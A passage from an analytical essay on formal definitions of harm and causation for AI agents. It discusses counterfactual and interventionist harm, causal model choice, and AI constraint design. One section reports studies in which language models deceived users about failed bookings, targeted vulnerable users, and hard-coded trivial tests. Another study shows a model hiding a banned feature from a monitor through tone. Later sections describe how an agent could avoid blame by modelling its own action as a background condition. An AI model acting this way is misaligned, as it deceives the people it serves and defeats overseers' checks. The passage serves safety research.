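A simulator avoids the problem, because the designer can replay the same user with the same random draws under both histories. Outside a simulator, the designer needs further assumptions or may only be able to bound the effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of Z removes the incentive, because the agent's action cannot change the estimate. But with a bad estimate, the agent optimises for a world that differs from the real one, so it may perform badly and have side effects that a better estimate would have avoided.

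### Harm along chosen routes

Richens and colleagues use the same tool to judge harm instead of to train agents. Their *path-specific harm* is the variant of the harm formula that handled the example of Batman's heart attack. To work out what would have happened under the default action, the checker lets the change of action spread only along chosen arrows and keeps every other influence as it actually was.

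Two of their stories share one set of equations:

- Bob has $2. Alice steals $1, which prevents Eve, a better thief, from stealing all of it.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her and shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

Bob's outcome has the value 2 if nobody touches him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve acts. The default is that Alice does nothing. If the checker includes all routes, Alice does no harm in either story, because Eve would have acted and left Bob with 0. If the checker ignores Alice's effect on Eve, Eve still does nothing under the default and Bob ends up with 2, so Alice does 1 unit of harm in both stories. Richens and colleagues want to count harm in the robbery but not in the shooting, so they ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and include it in the shooting. They include it there because Alice fired in order to have that effect.

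Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results obtained", and they ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who measure path-specific treatment effects also have to choose which paths to permit. They argue that the shooting has no single correct verdict, because its direct and total harm are different things.

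The two definitions handle the same difficulty in opposite ways, and both sides have a point. Halpern's definition holds variables at their actual values, and choosing suitable paths can reproduce that effect. Beckers and colleagues count an action as harmful if any such choice reveals harm, so under their definition the officer on the riverbank harmed the drowning soldier. Richens and colleagues avoid that result by picking one set of paths for each case, but someone has to pick it. A program that receives only the equations cannot distinguish the robbery from the shooting. If the right paths depend on why Alice acted, a checker needs to know the agent's reasons, and an agent could always claim that it acted to prevent something worse. A path-specific objective leaves less room for such claims because the designer marks the delicate state once, before training.

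### Attempts with language models

Language models trained on human approval show the incentive that Farquhar and colleagues worried about. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for this. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

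Detection worked poorly, as the manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, but the results still favour removing the incentive over trying to detect the behaviour it produces.

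Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), removed an incentive of this kind from language models by cutting different causal paths. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximises only its current reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the future. In the causal influence diagram, no action has a path to any later reward, so the agent has control incentives over its current state, reward and approval, but not over later states and rewards. Nobody has to mark part of the world as delicate, because effects beyond the current step count towards what the agent maximises only as far as the overseer foresees them.

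Researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, in two tasks with two steps each. In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high reward for bad code. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by tests that neither model saw.

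In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to pass the information to itself through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA model did not use nationality, and it did about as well as possible without it. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

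These results depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of a decision-making model finish the task and used its performance as the approval score. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen one. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer rather than how it turns out. *MONA* leaves open how much dependence on outcomes is safe, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to investigate this in a small grid world, using approval scores that a model has learned.

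MONA doesn't help with bad behaviour that takes only one step, such as code that hard-codes the expected answers. It also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the corresponding tendency, which it could have picked up elsewhere, so someone still has to test its behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes one such test for language-model agents. It compares two situations in which the agent is allowed to take a certain action, but the action helps with its task in only one of them. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, usefulness is affecting its behaviour.

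This kind of safety also reduces performance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who agreed with them would not have approved it. An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose purpose its overseer can understand, which excludes both harmful and excellent plans that nobody understands. They think the lost performance is probably not justified for current systems, where they would first try closer monitoring, but may be for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

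## Harm judged by the effects of interventions alone

As with many path-specific effects, no experiment can compare what happened to a patient with what would have happened to the same patient under a default action. Some statisticians conclude that a definition of harm should not require such comparisons. They judge an action by how people fare on average with and without a treatment, which a trial can measure.

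Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out two definitions side by side. For a treatment a and a default ā:

- A patient suffers *counterfactual harm* if U_a < U_ā, where these are the utilities that this same patient would have under a and under ā.
- A patient suffers *interventionist harm* if E[U | a, x] < E[U | ā, x], where x stands for the patient's *relevant features*.

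The relevant features are the largest set of characteristics, measured before treatment, for which the investigator knows whether the treatment helps or hurts on average. Suppose trials show that a drug helps women over 60, but nobody has studied its effect on those with kidney disease. A 70-year-old woman with kidney disease then counts only as a woman over 60.

Whether a treatment causes interventionist harm depends on what people knew about similar patients when they chose it. A patient who dies of an allergy to the drug that is better on average suffers counterfactual harm but not interventionist harm. The reverse is true of a patient who recovers on the worse drug but would have died on the better one.

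### Why the unseen outcome might not matter

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, start from a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient. Suppose 49% of similar patients recover with the treatment and 21% without it. If the doctor treats them all, 49% recover, and no other rule that uses the same information does better.

The doctor may still wonder whether the drug would kill this patient. She can't tell, so she has to average over the possibilities. The drug might save 28% of such patients and kill none, or save 49% and kill 21%. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 28 percentage points either way. She won't find out afterwards either, because she sees only the outcome of the treatment she chose. Dawid and Senn doubt that an outcome for the treatment not given even exists unless the world is deterministic, since recovery may depend on events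 after the treatment.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) say they are not promoting either approach, but they raise several problems with the counterfactual one. A policy that aims to avoid deaths caused by treatment, and counts them as worse than deaths that treatment failed to prevent, will in general lead to more deaths than a policy that minimises total deaths. Nobody could check from recorded outcomes whether the policy achieved its aim, because the records don't show which deaths the treatment caused.

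They also dispute that counterfactual harm is what "first, do no harm" means. Beauchamp and Childress's standard textbook of medical ethics extends the duty to include not imposing *risks* of harm, and treats the duty as breached when someone departs from due care. If trials find two treatments equally good on average, a doctor who gives either one may be exercising due care, even though each treatment may kill some patients whom the other would have saved.

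American malpractice law seems to favour the counterfactual definition of harm, since its test is whether the patient would have been fine but for the doctor's act. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that, if courts require certainty about this, they don't need to know how the same patient would fare both with and without the treatment. Courts can be certain only when such patients always survive without the treatment and always die with it, and average outcomes are enough to establish both facts. But civil courts usually require only that the claim be more likely true than not, and averages often leave that question open.

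### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud found the circle of three treatments in a hypothetical example about patients with latent tuberculosis (TB), an infection that has not yet become active disease.

| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| TB resistant to strong antibiotics | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
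| TB resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent TB | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cured, with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cured, without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average utility | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain from it as would lose. It first replaces no treatment with strong antibiotics. The half of patients whom they cure all gain, as does anyone who would otherwise have died, so between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain, depending on how patients' outcomes with and without the drug pair up. It then replaces strong antibiotics with weak ones, and again between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing, so by its own rule the hospital should now go back to no treatment.

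The circle arises because the rule counts only whether each patient does better or worse, not by how much. Saving a patient from death counts the same as sparing a patient some nausea. Knowing the paired outcomes would not help. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better on every treatment, and exactly 2/3 of patients gain at each step round the circle. (One of the four groups they list has an outcome that contradicts the trial figures, but the 2/3 is right once that is corrected.)

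Interventionist harm avoids the circle because it compares treatments by their average utilities, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. Here all three averages are equal, so none of the options harms anyone relative to another. But the ranking depends on the utilities, and Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable choice of them can produce any order. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the averages are about 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones, so strong antibiotics are best. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are about 6.7 for no treatment, 5 for strong antibiotics and 5.8 for weak ones, so leaving the patient untreated is best.

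Their example is an objection to counting patients, but not to every comparison with a default. The harm measure of Richens and colleagues accounts for how much each patient loses, and it can't produce this circle even if each new treatment becomes the next default. Suppose an agent switches treatments only when the expected gain in utility is at least λ times the expected harm. A patient who is worse off on C than on A must have lost at least the difference in total over the steps from A to B and from B to C. The harm of switching directly from A to C is therefore no greater than the sum of the harms of the two steps, while the gains add up exactly. If the agent would accept both steps, it would also accept the direct switch.

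Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend counterfactual utilities more generally. They concede that pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. In their example, three lotteries have equally likely prizes of (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7). If the draws are independent, each lottery beats the next with probability 5/9, and the last beats the first with the same probability. They deny that this is irrational, because for someone who cares about what might have been, choosing the first lottery over the second differs from choosing it over the third. They prove that preferences over descriptions that include the outcomes of the options not taken satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice.

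This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help a hospital that receives new drugs one at a time and must decide each time whether to switch. Koch and colleagues also consider judging every option against a complete list of alternatives. That always gives a consistent ranking, but the order of two treatments can depend on a third that the doctor isn't considering.

### Deaths that the drug caused

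Pearl takes the other side of this dispute. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which 10% of patients die on a drug and 10% die on a placebo. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If nobody can tell the patients apart, the drug does no interventionist harm in either case.

Mueller and Pearl think patients would care about the difference. Suppose the drug also relieves pain for a while. If it does nothing else, everyone would happily take it. If it kills 10% of patients, those who don't urgently need the relief would be scared off, while some in unbearable pain might accept the risk for a chance of being cured. An interventionist could reply that a patient who refuses the drug still has a 10% chance of dying, so refusing gives up the pain relief without making the patient any safer.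 That seems right as advice to a patient who wants to live, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor should mind causing the death.

Mueller and Pearl's main example concerns a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, for men and women alike. After its approval, a survey finds that 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% survive whether they chose the drug or not. Among women, 27% of those who chose it survive, and 70% of those who didn't. By combining the trial with the survey, they calculate that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a decision to make and his doctor should know the risk. If researchers could find a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

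Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who treats only if the chance of saving the patient is more than three times the chance of killing him. For men, these chances are 49% and 21%, so this doctor would not treat them, and only 21% of them would survive. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

In a later commentary, Mueller and Pearl called the counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies". Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that this comparison is unfair, because Mueller and Pearl used the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. The survey also shows what each man would have chosen, which is a feature an interventionist can use. Together with the trial, it implies the following:

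| Men | Share of all men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would avoid the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The drug therefore does interventionist harm to men who would avoid it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose, and follows his answer, achieves the 70% survival that Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach with a marker. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, when researchers can properly combine experimental and observational data, the interventionist and counterfactual analyses detect harm in exactly the same cases.

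This is a good reply to the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect the danger. But two approaches can detect harm in the same cases and still lead to different decisions. If a man is unconscious and nobody knows what he would have chosen, an interventionist treats him, while a doctor who weighs deaths caused by the drug three times as heavily does not.

The example is also extreme, since every man who gets the opposite of what he would have chosen dies. And it requires the people in the trial and in the survey to be alike, which Dawid and Senn think is implausible. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, two trials with nearly identical protocols. The two groups of patients differed in important ways from the start, and even those who took the same drug had different outcomes in the two trials.

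### Roulette and bail

The dispute over weights remains even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. The statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate this with a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Suppose a decision-maker gets one point for choosing the first game when only the second would have killed the player, and half a point for choosing the second when only the first would have. If the two results are independent, these cases have probabilities 5/42 and 6/42. The first game's expected score is therefore 5/42 and the second's is 3/42, so the decision-maker prefers the game that is more likely to kill.

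Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a different case. A judge can release a defendant, who then has a 5/6 chance of not being rearrested before trial, or demand cash bail, which raises that chance to 6/7. If the outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of 12% who would not have been rearrested if released. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues conclude that a utility function can be sensible in one setting and absurd in another, which is also true of ordinary utilities.

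An interventionist judge could also choose release by subtracting a fixed amount from the utility of imposing bail. But that deduction applies to every defendant given bail. An ordinary utility function cannot express a particular concern for the defendants whom bail drives into crime.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy is to apply the utility to each person's *chance* of survival, which favours the safer game. Koch and colleagues object that the result depends on how the formula is written. Two versions that give the same result whenever the outcomes are certain can give different results when they are not, and one still favours the more dangerous game.

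### What a constraint of this kind permits

A checker built on interventionist harm would forbid an action a whenever

E[U | a, x] < E[U | ā, x]

for anyone it affects, perhaps with some tolerance for small differences. It needs average outcomes for each action and each kind of person, but no equations for what would have happened to an individual. Its designers could test its predictions by running trials and counting outcomes.

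When a storm is possible, switching off the hospital's generator lowers the patients' average utility, so the checker forbids it. This loss equals the expected harm under Richens and colleagues' measure, because leaving the generator on is never worse for the patients.

The two definitions give different results for the disease with two treatments that each save 80% of patients. An interventionist checker permits both, although in Richens and colleagues' model the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived untreated, 10% of the total. The checker would permit the second treatment even if it used the correct causal model, which includes those deaths, as long as nobody could tell in advance which patients would die.

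If someone can identify those patients, the constraint protects them, because they become a group with its own average. The constraint also forbids killing Billy for his organs, because it applies to each person separately and Billy's own prospects get much worse. A checker that used only the average over all six people would permit the killing.

Whether an action counts as interventionist harm depends on what someone has measured. In Mueller and Pearl's example, giving the drug to every man does no interventionist harm if the checker knows only their sex, but it harms 30% of them once the checker knows whether each would have chosen to take it. An agent that decides which questions to ask could avoid a finding of harm by asking fewer, so the constraint also needs a rule about what the agent must find out before it acts.

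The constraint also misses harm that would have happened anyway. If lightning is certain to burn the forest, the checker permits the arson, as the but-for checker did. After the fire, the average effects of interventions do not help determine whether the match or the lightning burnt the forest.

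## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

A checker needs a causal model to determine whether the match or the lightning burnt the forest, and somebody has to choose the model's variables. Experiments can test the model's equations, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, but they can't settle which variables to use. After a serious traffic accident, an engineer might blame the road design, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. All four answers are reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate each one.

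That kind of disagreement is fairly harmless, because an accident can have four causes at once. It is worse when an act is a cause in one model but not in another whose equations are just as accurate. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares the set of variables to the language of a discussion, in which nobody can create new events partway through. It offers no technique for settling which model is right. Halpern and Pearl call the choice of model ultimately subjective and say it depends partly on the model's purpose.

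### Too few variables

Suzy's and Billy's throws play the same role in the three-variable model, so distinguishing them requires variables for whose rock hit. Those variables are easy to interpret because a witness could see the hits. In a case from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, it is less clear what the extra variables stand for.

A switch connects a bulb to either a left battery or a right battery. Both batteries are in place, the switch points right, and the bulb is lit. The updated Halpern–Pearl definition counts the left battery as a cause, although it seems irrelevant, because the bulb would depend on it if the switch pointed left. Under the modified definition, the left battery is part of a cause, together with the switch position. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, avoids these verdicts by adding two variables, one for whether the left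 battery is lighting the bulb and one for whether the right battery is. Because the left battery is not lighting the bulb, it is then neither a cause nor part of one under either definition.

Halpern then describes a second circuit. If the right battery is present, the bulb lights when the left battery is present or the switch points right. If the right battery is missing, the bulb lights only when the left battery is present and the switch points left. This circuit responds to all eight combinations of batteries and switch exactly as the first does, so the equation for the bulb is the same. Yet here it seems reasonable to count the left battery as a cause, and it is a cause in a model with variables for these two mechanisms.

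The circuits behave differently only if someone interferes with the inside, for example by breaking the left-hand connection. Moving batteries and flipping the switch would not reveal the difference. Halpern accepts that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it, but he also allows "structuring" variables that have no physical counterpart and only help to organise the story. Allowing these in a harm constraint seems a mistake, since the verdict would then depend on something that nobody can test.

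### Missing values and false alternatives

The values a variable can take can affect the verdict as much as the choice of the variable itself. When the sergeant and the major give the same order, and each officer's variable has only the values "gave this order" and "gave no order", the model can't represent conflicting orders. Under the modified definition, each order is then only part of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock add a third value, "some other order", so that the equations can represent the major outranking the sergeant. The major's order is then the only cause.

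Adding an option that nobody took can also create causes. In the election that a candidate won by 17 votes to 2, the two opposing votes are not causes of her win. If the voters could also have chosen a third candidate, the updated definition makes each opposing vote a cause. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, she would have led by 9 to 8, and a switch by either opposing voter to the third candidate would then have produced a tie. Halpern defends this kind of result in some cases, since people do say that Ralph Nader's candidacy caused Al Gore to lose the 2000 election.

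A modeller can also treat two events as alternatives when they are not. Suppose one variable, H, is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. The bottle breaks at either value, so its breaking never depends on Suzy's throw, and her throw is no longer a cause in the model. But both rocks could hit, or neither, so the better model has a separate variable for each hit. The opposite mistake is to split one fact into two variables. If one variable records whether Martha says hello and another whether she says hello loudly, the model includes an impossible combination in which she says hello loudly without saying hello.

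Some bad choices of variables lead to false predictions, which makes them easier to catch. For example, a careless camper will go camping in early June unless the forest burns in May, and if he goes, he will burn it down. With a single variable for whether there is a fire, the equations are circular and have no solution. Halpern and Pearl once used a variable with three values: no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June. The resulting equations imply that starting a fire in June would make the camper go camping in early June. Using a separate variable for each month's fire removes the problem.

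### Hall's contrived variable

Ned Hall devised a case in which a peculiar variable makes an unrelated event a cause. Halpern gives a simplified version, which can be pictured with two buildings. Switch A controls lamp B in one building, and switch D controls lamp E in the other, so B = A and E = D. Both switches and both lamps are on. D is a cause of E being lit but has no effect on B.

The modeller can replace A with a variable X, which is 1 if the two switches match and 0 if they don't. Switch A is on exactly when X = D, so the equation for lamp B becomes "B = 1 if X = D, and otherwise 0". If the modeller takes X as given, turning D off while X stays at 1 puts out lamp B, so D is a cause of B being lit.

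Hall calls this result "plainly silly" and thinks that making it relative to a model doesn't make it less silly. Halpern replies that the model suits a different story, in which David asks Edward which party he prefers, and Xavier asks Carol, who knows only whether Betty and Edward agree. David reports that Edward prefers the Democrats, Carol says that the two agree, and a clerk therefore records Betty as a Democrat. In that story, David's report is a cause of the record.

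Halpern is right about the poll. In the two-buildings example, though, the model's equations are false, and anyone can check this by turning off D and seeing that lamp B stays lit. Testing the equations seems to be enough to reject this model, even though its variable is also odd.

The silly verdict returns if X responds to D, as matching really does. Turning D off then changes X to 0, so X = D and the model correctly predicts that B stays lit. But the Halpern–Pearl definitions allow a checker to hold X at its actual value of 1 while it turns D off, and then the lamp goes out, which makes D a cause of B again. The prediction that the lamp goes out is also correct, since keeping the switches matched after D goes off would require turning off A. Testing the model's equations therefore isn't enough to exclude it, and a rule about which variables are legitimate is needed.

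### Whether the verdict can keep changing

Adding variables to a model can change the result, so a lawyer or an engineer will want to know whether the verdict eventually stops changing. Halpern considers only additions that preserve the relations among the original variables. The larger model is then a *conservative extension* of the smaller one, meaning that every intervention on the original variables has the same effect on the original variables in both models.

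Suppose the generator has failed, the storm has cut the mains and the ward is dark (P = 1). Earlier that evening, an agent locked a storeroom that holds a spare battery (K = 1).

1. With only K and P in the model, unlocking the storeroom leaves the ward dark, so the lock is not a cause.
2. Add N, which is 1 if nobody goes to look for the battery. Nobody did. The ward stays dark if nobody looks or if the door is locked, so P = max(K, N). As long as nobody looks, the lock makes no difference, just as in the first model. But if somebody had looked, the lock would have decided the outcome. Under the updated definition, the lock is now a cause.
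3. Add T, which is 1 if the lock actually turns somebody away. Then T = min(K, 1 − N) and P = max(N, T). The lock turned nobody away, so T = 0. This is the structure of Suzy and Billy, with the lock in Billy's place, and the lock is not a cause.

| Variables in the model | Updated definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Lock, ward | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lock, ward, whether anyone looks | Cause | Part of a cause |
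| The same, and whether the lock turns anyone away | Not a cause | Neither a cause nor part of one |

Halpern proves that, under the updated definition, adding variables can keep reversing the verdict forever. His construction, which is more abstract than the storeroom example, starts from any two unrelated events. He adds one variable that makes the first event a cause of the second, then another that stops it from being a cause, and so on. Each model is a conservative extension of the one before.

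The modified definition resists this better in one respect. An event that is a cause by itself remains one in any conservative extension, however many variables are added. Halpern shows that such an extension preserves every claim about what interventions on the old variables would do to them. One such claim is that the outcome would not occur if we undid the event and held certain old variables at their actual values, and a single event needs nothing more to be a cause under the modified definition. Parts of causes are not protected in this way. In Halpern's endless sequence, the first event alternates between being part of a cause and being neither a cause nor part of one. A harm constraint must cover parts of causes to forbid arson in a forest that lightning will burn anyway, and a constraint that does so is unstable in the same way.

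The theorem is about models that someone could write. For a model of a real case, each added variable must also describe that case accurately, and nobody has shown that a real blackout has an endless series of such variables. Halpern finds the result disconcerting but not a real problem. A child may learn that a rock has to hit the bottle to break it, and later learn a few other conditions, but most undiscovered features matter only in highly abnormal circumstances.

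Halpern makes this precise with a *normality ordering*, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal. A checker may use an altered situation to show that something is a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. If no situation in which a new variable departs from its equation is as normal as the actual one, conservative additions cannot turn an event that is not a cause by itself into one. A pair of events can still change once from not being a cause to being one. In Halpern's example of a vote that passes through two optical scanners, the two readings together become a cause of the win and then stop being one.

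In the storeroom example, the condition requires looking for a battery to be less normal than not looking. That is plausible on an ordinary night, but in a blackout staff would normally look, so the condition fails and the lock can become a cause. Halpern admits that his assumption is strong, because rankings of normality usually ignore the particular context. For example, it isn't strange for Suzy and Billy to throw no rocks, even though they did on this occasion.

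### Rules for an acceptable model

Many philosophers therefore try to restrict the variables in advance. Jenn McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, sets out three rules that most of the literature presupposes:

- Exclusivity: a variable's values must rule each other out.
- Exhaustivity: they must cover all the alternatives. McDonald attributes this rule to several writers, including James Woodward in his 2016 paper on variable choice.
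- Distinctness: values of different variables must not depend on each other logically or conceptually, or as part and whole.

The variable H breaks the first two rules because it is possible for both rocks to hit, or for neither to. Hall's X breaks the distinctness rule because its definition includes D.

McDonald objects that a set of variables satisfies these rules only relative to a range of possibilities. For example, one switch might control two lamps through a single piece of copper that can close only one circuit at a time. If the wiring is fixed, the lamps cannot be lit together, so a single variable should represent them. If someone could add a second piece of copper, both lamps could be lit at once, so each needs its own variable. Both models are acceptable, and they differ only in what they hold fixed.

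The choice of variables affects verdicts about blame. In a case from Carolina Sartorio that McDonald extends, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. The greenhouse is open for only twenty minutes, and biscuits are available only during those minutes, at the far side of the palace. "Eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" are therefore exclusive and exhaustive, and eating the biscuits caused the plant's death. It would not have been a cause if he could have done both. Most theories count an event as a cause if it is one in at least one acceptable model, so they imply that eating the biscuits caused the death. McDonald concludes that causal claims hold only relative to a range of possibilities, but that once the range is fixed, their truth doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

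If an agent receives two emergency calls and the model assumes it can answer only one, then answering the first is a cause of whatever happens to the second caller. If the model assumes the agent can answer both, only the agent's failure to answer the second call is a cause. A constraint would need to state which assumption the model makes.

McDonald writes that the literature has no complete and precise account of what makes a model apt, and that none seems to be on the way. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* adds a further principle because some situations share the same equations but seem to have different causes.

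### Theories that give one verdict in every correct model

Another approach accepts that many models are correct and looks for a definition that gives the same verdict in all of them. *A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow, 2021) proposes a definition whose verdict is meant to stay the same when an inessential variable is removed. A 2018 draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, explains which variables are inessential. A background variable is inessential if, with its actual value written into the equations, each remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. An intermediate variable must pass the same test, and it must also have one variable acting on it, act on at most one variable, and have no direct route around it.

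The Halpern–Pearl definitions fail this requirement. In an example adapted from Gallow, a tax bill needs one more vote. Donors have won over both Sammy and Tammy, but Tammy would rather not anger her constituents, so she will vote yes only if Sammy doesn't agree to. He agrees and votes yes, and the bill passes. If we hold Tammy's vote at its actual "no" and suppose that Sammy had not agreed, the bill fails, so the definitions count his agreement as a cause.

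If we now treat the donations to Tammy as given, we can leave them out of the model. Tammy's vote then only links Sammy's refusal to the bill, so we can leave that out too. In the remaining equation, the bill passes if Sammy votes yes or if he hasn't agreed. Without his agreement the bill passes, whatever we hold fixed, so his agreement is no longer a cause. Together, the two removals take out the fact that the earlier verdict relied on, though both look harmless.

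Gallow's theory instead looks at whether each step on a path depends on the step before it, with limits on which chains of steps count. On this view, a cause passes *deviant* behaviour, meaning a departure from some default state, on to its effect. The equations alone can't supply the defaults. With a suitable choice of variables, the equations for the tax bill also describe a boulder that comes loose above a hiker, who sees it and jumps clear, yet nobody thinks that the boulder saved his life. In Gallow's cases a neuron's default is to stay dormant, and he leaves open how to find the default state of anything else. A checker that used this theory would move part of the dispute from the choice of variables to the choice of defaults.

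The theory also relies on a standard for which models are correct. Gallow rejects the model in which Sammy and Tammy play identical roles, since it wrongly gives them separate, parallel routes to the result. That is sensible, but a checker with only that model would be outside the theory's guarantee. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, regard Gallow's theory as the strongest rival to their own, but argue that theirs agrees better with people's causal judgements.

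Gallow mentions two simpler rules for handling many models. The first counts an event as a cause if any correct model makes it one, and the second only if all correct models do. In a constraint, the first rule is the cautious choice, and it would forbid locking the storeroom once somebody thought to include the battery in a model. The second would allow any act that some correct but coarse model doesn't count as a cause.

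### When one set of variables has a better claim than the rest

A system's specification sometimes determines the variables, as in the work by Beer and colleagues that Halpern cites, which uses actual causation to explain software errors. The same is partly true of an agent that controls a generator through a fixed interface, but the specification does not include the patients or the storm.

For a harm outside software, the best evidence would come from combining the rival models. Each side names the variables it thinks matter. Investigators discard those that correspond to nothing anyone could change and test the equations for the rest by experiment. They put the remaining variables into one model and check whether the verdict changes as they add more. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a verdict that stays the same under all further additions is a strong reason to accept the model that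 first produced it. Nobody can check every possible addition, but investigators can check those the parties can name. If the verdict stays the same under all of these, it doesn't matter that no single set of variables is uniquely correct.

The models may still disagree after all the testing, because one side assumes that the night staff could have looked for the battery and the other assumes that they could not. If the disagreement is about keys and staffing, an inquiry can resolve it. If it is about what the staff ought to have done, a hospital policy has to settle it, preferably before the blackout. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), which applies the modified definition, assumes that its models are correct and detailed enough, and asks that people discuss each model, with a clear rationale, and ideally have it peer reviewed. That would be reasonable for a model that engineers write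 once for a hospital, but much harder to do for one that an agent writes in the seconds before it acts.

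## An agent that treats its own action as a background condition

When lightning starts a forest fire, lawyers call the lightning a cause and the oxygen in the air a mere *condition*, although the fire needed both. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that the law treats this distinction as important but does not seem to have formalised it carefully. He suggests using the causal model to define it: "conditions are exogenous, (potential) causes are endogenous". Oxygen is then a condition because the modeller takes it for granted.

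An agent that writes its own causal model can treat its own action as a background condition, as Halpern treats the oxygen in a fire, without writing anything false. If it lists the action with the other conditions it takes for granted, such as the fuel in the tank and the wiring of the ward, only other events remain as possible causes.

### Moving the action outside the model

In the full model of the dark ward, U = (i, j), A = i, S = j and P = min(A, S), and the agent's action and the storm are both but-for causes of the blackout. Suppose the agent removes A from the endogenous variables and writes i where A stood:

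- S = j
- P = min(i, S)

In the context (1, 1) these equations still give S = 1 and P = 1, which is what happened. The claim that switching off the generator caused the blackout requires formulas such as A = 1 or [A ← 0](P = 0). The formal language allows only endogenous variables in such formulas, and A is no longer one. The claim therefore cannot be stated in this model, which is different from being false, and conditions AC1 to AC3 never apply to it.

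The storm still passes the but-for test, since setting S to 0 gives P = min(1, 0) = 0. S is the only endogenous variable left apart from the blackout, so the storm is the only cause.

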